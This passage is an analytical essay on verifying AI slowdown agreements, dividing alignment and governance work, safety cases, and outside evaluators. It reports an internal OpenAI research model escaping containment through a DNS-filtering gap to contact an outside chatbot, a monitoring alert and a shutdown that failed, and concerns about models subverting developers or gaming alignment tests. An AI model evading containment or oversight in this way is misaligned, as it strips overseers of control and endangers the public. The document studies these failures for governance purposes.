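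In a known data centre, it is hard to tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, because the same chips do both. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record every job their chips run and that an independent auditor check the records. They admit that their basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%.

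With a 6% error, a limit on total research is much easier to check than a ban on any single run. If a company has promised to cut its research on more capable AI from two thirds of its computing to a fifth, an error of that size hardly matters. But if a company with a million H100s could hide the work of 6% of them, those 60,000 chips could finish a banned run of 10^26 operations in about 48 days.

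Inspectors with full access may still be unable to share what they saw. METR had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely report its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Rival countries would worry even more about helping each other in this way. One possible solution is for inspectors to rerun a random sample of the recorded training steps on secure computers and report only whether the results match. The inspected country would then reveal less, but engineers would have to build computers that both sides trust.

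Whistleblowing is the cheapest of these checks and needs no new technology. Whistleblowers can report a hidden site that inspections of declared sites would miss. But as AI takes over more research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer will be able to report it.

### How seismology made nuclear test limits checkable

The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions but couldn't reliably tell small ones from earthquakes, and the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

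Seismologists gradually got better at telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake makes blocks of rock slide past each other. When the two send equally strong waves through the earth, the earthquake usually produces stronger waves along the surface. By comparing the two kinds of wave, seismologists could identify most explosions from thousands of kilometres away.

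In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, so they had to estimate the size of each explosion. American officials repeatedly concluded that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, but many seismologists disagreed. Seismic waves lose less strength under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than under the American site in Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada could make a legal Soviet explosion look two or three times too large. In 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

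Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests is an encouraging precedent for technical work on verification, but seismologists had two advantages. First, an explosion sends waves around the world whether or not the country testing the bomb cooperates, whereas a training run uses electricity and gives off heat just as other work in a data centre does. Second, a limit on explosive yield stays meaningful over time, because 150 kilotons does as much damage now as it did in 1974. A limit on computation does not, because 10^26 operations produce a more capable model every year.

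### How good the checks have to be

Countries that want an agreement to work may not need perfect checks. Suppose a country would gain 10 from cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught. It does better by complying if the chance of getting caught is above one third. In a stag hunt, even weaker checks may be enough. Larsen and colleagues make a similar case for a limit on loss. They expect companies to find ways around it, but they think auditors would notice the worst abuses and people could then improve the rule.

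This is a good reason not to wait for perfect verification, but the checks still have to detect breaches in time. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If inspectors take a year to discover a breach, the violator could already have a larger lead than any company has now. A penalty of 20 won't deter a country that expects to be too powerful to punish by then.

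False alarms can also end an agreement that both countries are keeping. Suppose each country is 90% sure that the other is honest, and that the checks detect 60% of cheats in a year but also flag 5% of honest countries. The chance that a flagged country has cheated is then 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%. A country that resumed the race after every alarm would be wrong 43% of the time. The parties would need a way to investigate alarms before responding, much as the Americans and Soviets did by measuring each other's nuclear tests.

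Imperfect checks also become less adequate over time. If developers keep discovering better methods but don't use them, a country that leaves the agreement, or steals the methods, can advance very quickly. If the methods improve sixfold each year, after two years that country could start as though it had 36 times as much computing. Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay is still worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. That seems right, but cheating still gets more tempting the longer the agreement lasts.

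Penalties may weaken too. *Keep the Future Human* would deny advanced chips to countries outside the agreement. This is a serious threat to a country that needs 29,000 new chips, but not to one that can do the same work with 800 old ones.

Willing parties could therefore probably manage a slowdown of a year or two with checks they could put in place fairly soon. A halt lasting decades would need much better checks. In a blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting research on more capable AI to 15% of companies' computing from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. They don't think a year is likely to be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want people to use that time to set up a more durable agreement. By then, that agreement's inspectors might have to find training runs several times smaller than the ones they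 would look for today.

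## How alignment research and governance can divide the work

Engineers and diplomats would both have to help check compliance with an AI agreement, but they could mostly work separately, as seismologists and arms negotiators did. Whether this split suits other tasks depends on what each group needs from the other and what goes wrong without it.

### Reasons to split the work

Alignment research and governance each take years to learn, so few people can both explain why a network learned the wrong rule and draft a treaty.

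Dividing the work can also make checks more independent, because people who build a model usually want it to pass. But outside reviewers need their own methods as well as a different employer. Suppose a company's review and an outside review each miss 20% of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. If the outside reviewers rely on the company's tests and therefore miss 80% of the faults the company missed, 16% get past both.

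Either kind of work can also continue while the other is stalled. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Researchers studying how models learn could keep working whatever Trump decided.

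MIRI spent years on the mathematics of aligning very capable systems. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would come first, because MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and MIRI released a draft treaty later that year. MIRI gave up most of its alignment research, but it took up a different kind of technical work by setting up a technical governance team, which works on problems such as verification.

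It is hard to say how much the campaign has achieved. The heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, but the Hugging Face attack that summer probably did more to persuade them. MIRI's change makes sense for someone who thinks alignment is almost hopeless in the time available. Someone who shares Leike's view that alignment looks solvable should probably stay in technical research. Since nobody knows who is right, it seems good that different groups are trying different approaches.

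### Basic research and tests of dangerous capability

Research on how models learn and generalise is the easiest task to give to a separate group, because the researchers rarely need anything from politicians. But they need access to capable models, which companies control. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model did unwanted things that existing tests had missed. Researchers without access to such a model may end up studying the faults of an older one.

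Lawmakers need researchers to tell them which facts about today's models will probably hold for the next ones. Otherwise, they may write rules that soon stop working, such as a fixed limit on computing power.

Engineers can build tests for dangerous capabilities on their own, but someone also has to decide which results are too dangerous and what should happen then. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity and began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding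 each step. If OpenAI had not set the consequences in advance, it would have had to choose them when it already had a valuable product to release.

People who set such levels need engineers to tell them whether the levels can be measured. METR had access to extensive private data about the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A law requiring a halt at that threshold might only have led to a dispute over whether the models had crossed it.

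### Safety cases and rules on release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. For AI, one might include the four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' intentions.
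2. Demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour.
3. The model hasn't attempted it during use inside the company.
4. People could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth. If a model could plan sabotage without leaving readable traces, a clean record would be much weaker evidence. A reviewer who checked each claim separately might miss this dependence.

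Engineers have to gather the evidence about how safe a system is, but the people who bear the risk should have a say in how safe it must be. If nobody outside the company sets that standard, the developer judges its own work. Outside reviewers also depend on engineers having good methods, because without those methods a reviewer can do little more than check that the paperwork is complete.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational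 north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

Cotra's criticism is a strong reason not to give a model an official pass after an audit, but a much weaker reason not to publish the argument, because publishing it would let other researchers attack its weak points. The Y2K standard, PD2000-1, needed only four rules, but nobody can yet write an equivalent for AI.

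Rules on release are more political, because a release can endanger people who never agreed to the risk. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses them against 65 criteria, notes that new laws increasingly include these frameworks in reporting requirements. If a law only makes a company report on its own framework, the company still chooses how strict that framework is. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release.

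Without engineers' advice, officials may regulate the wrong stage of a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

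### Choosing whom a system should serve

Engineers can work on making an AI system follow someone's intentions, but whose intentions it should follow is a political question. Even if alignment means only following intentions, a developer and a user can want different things, for instance when a user asks for help with a cyberattack. Engineers need someone with legitimate authority to decide whose wishes come first. Otherwise they make that decision themselves through the training examples they choose, perhaps without noticing.

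In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and they favour limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Many people would agree, but a private company is proposing principles that would affect everyone. Officials who wanted to adopt such a limit would also need engineers to work out how to measure it.

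Engineers can't do all the remaining alignment work alone either. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that alignment requires experiments on people. One way to teach a system what people want is to ask them many questions and train it on their answers. But people have biases and limited knowledge, so the result depends on human psychology as well as the training method.

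Their main example is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first system points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person might not have thought of either point but can judge both. Developers would train the systems to win such debates, hoping that the most convincing arguments lead to true and useful answers.

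Irving and Askell suspect that debate between AI systems works only if the human judge is good enough. A careful judge lets an honest debater expose mistakes, but a biased judge may teach both systems to exploit the bias. Researchers can study this without AI by having people play the debaters, though they need social scientists to design the experiments well. Technical work therefore includes social science as well as machine learning. That doesn't make it political, since researchers can measure how often judges fall for a misleading argument without anyone agreeing on a law.

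Irving and Askell mostly consider one person's values, because that problem is already hard. They expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing about what is good, even after long reflection. When a decision depends on such a disagreement, they suggest a system can choose an action that is reasonable either way, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They think inaction is usually a safe fallback. That seems sensible for one cautious developer, but waiting is a bigger disadvantage when rivals' systems act immediately, so someone may still have to restrain the rivals.

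### The objection from system safety

Some researchers think that dividing the work can create danger. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies the ideas of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in systems that software helps to control. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and the institutions around it, so making one part highly reliable is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

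In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla's first statement stressed drivers' duty to stay engaged. Investigators found that the car's software could not identify the lorry and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. If one team had been responsible only for the software and another only for the drivers, each could have blamed the other.

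Dobbe also describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a system to sort families by risk and wrongly accused more than 26,000 of them of fraud. A more accurate system might have led to fewer false accusations, but the families also needed a proper way to challenge the accusations.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that technical methods alone can't make AI safe, because the harm also depends on the people and institutions that use it. They also argued that technologists shouldn't decide by themselves which risks matter.

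This argument is convincing about release rules and the choice of whom a system should serve, but less convincing as an objection to separate research on how models learn, because that research doesn't impose a decision on anyone. Dobbe's own approach also divides some of the work. People examine the whole system for hazards, turn the hazards into constraints, and then divide up responsibility for enforcing them. Groups most need to work together on the search for hazards, because a danger that falls between two groups' responsibilities is easy for both to miss.

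Advanced AI may also be an unusual case for Leveson's principle. A model that can find flaws in well-protected computers might defeat the safeguards around it, whereas a car that can't see a lorry doesn't disable the crash barriers. Making the model itself reliable therefore matters more than it would for most parts of a system.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

That summer, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Despite these measures, an internal research model gained limited internet access on 20 September. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address directory, and used that gap to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question.

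The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody stopped the run by hand until about two and a half hours later.

Dobbe lists four things that anyone controlling a process needs: a goal, a way to observe the process, a way to act on it, and an accurate understanding of how it works. OpenAI's goal was to keep the model offline, and its monitors observed the breach. But its engineers had misunderstood their own barrier, and its means of acting failed. In August, the company had said staff should pause a run if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If the September alert had that priority, staff were about two hours late.

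Better alignment might have stopped the model from looking for a way out, and better filtering would have closed the one it found. But flaws in alignment and filtering don't explain why a run continued for hours after a person had seen the alert. That was partly a problem with how responsibilities were assigned, which engineers working only on the model could easily have missed.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It planned to resume after validating its fixes and testing them against more attacks. The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped. It planned a new training run with further alignment work.

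Frontier training now takes place offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its barriers and found new ways through them. Monitors now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The faster halt would have made little difference in September, because hours passed before anyone gave the order. If it works next time, the automatic stop is more important.

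The company has also introduced safety cases, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. These reviews give people a scheduled chance to say no, which an engineer who notices a problem halfway through a run may not have.

Such safeguards take a fair amount of extra computing. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. If everything had to be monitored, the same amount of computing would do 1/1.2, or about 83%, as much work. In Christiano's terms, that is an efficiency gap of about 17%, more than the 10% he thought society could probably handle but far less than a tenfold gap. One company can sustain this for a while, but a rival that skipped monitoring would have an advantage.

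OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming and decided for itself whether it had met them. Its engineers may have judged this well, but outsiders had little way to check.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Amodei and Altman each promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

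OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of two of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
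| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, their written reasoning and selected tests |
| Independence | Some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees | Apollo has worked with OpenAI before | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff |
| Right to publish | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, though not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

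METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The fourth group, Goodfire, will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access isn't "employee-like".

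Evaluators' limited access to staff is a particular weakness. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. It can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

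Anthropic's terms are better, and they improved quickly. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they worked under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic made no redactions. Under the new agreement, Anthropic removed much of METR's most informative evidence from the November assessment, but METR could tell readers about the removals. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement, which they cannot check.

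Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside. METR has since shown some independence by publicly questioning whether Anthropic's models had crossed the warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law, while Anthropic gave METR its access voluntarily.

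Transluce will at least send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some power over the company will see what the public can't. A law could go further by guaranteeing evaluators' access and letting a regulator halt a training run on their advice. But Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, which have to come from technical work.
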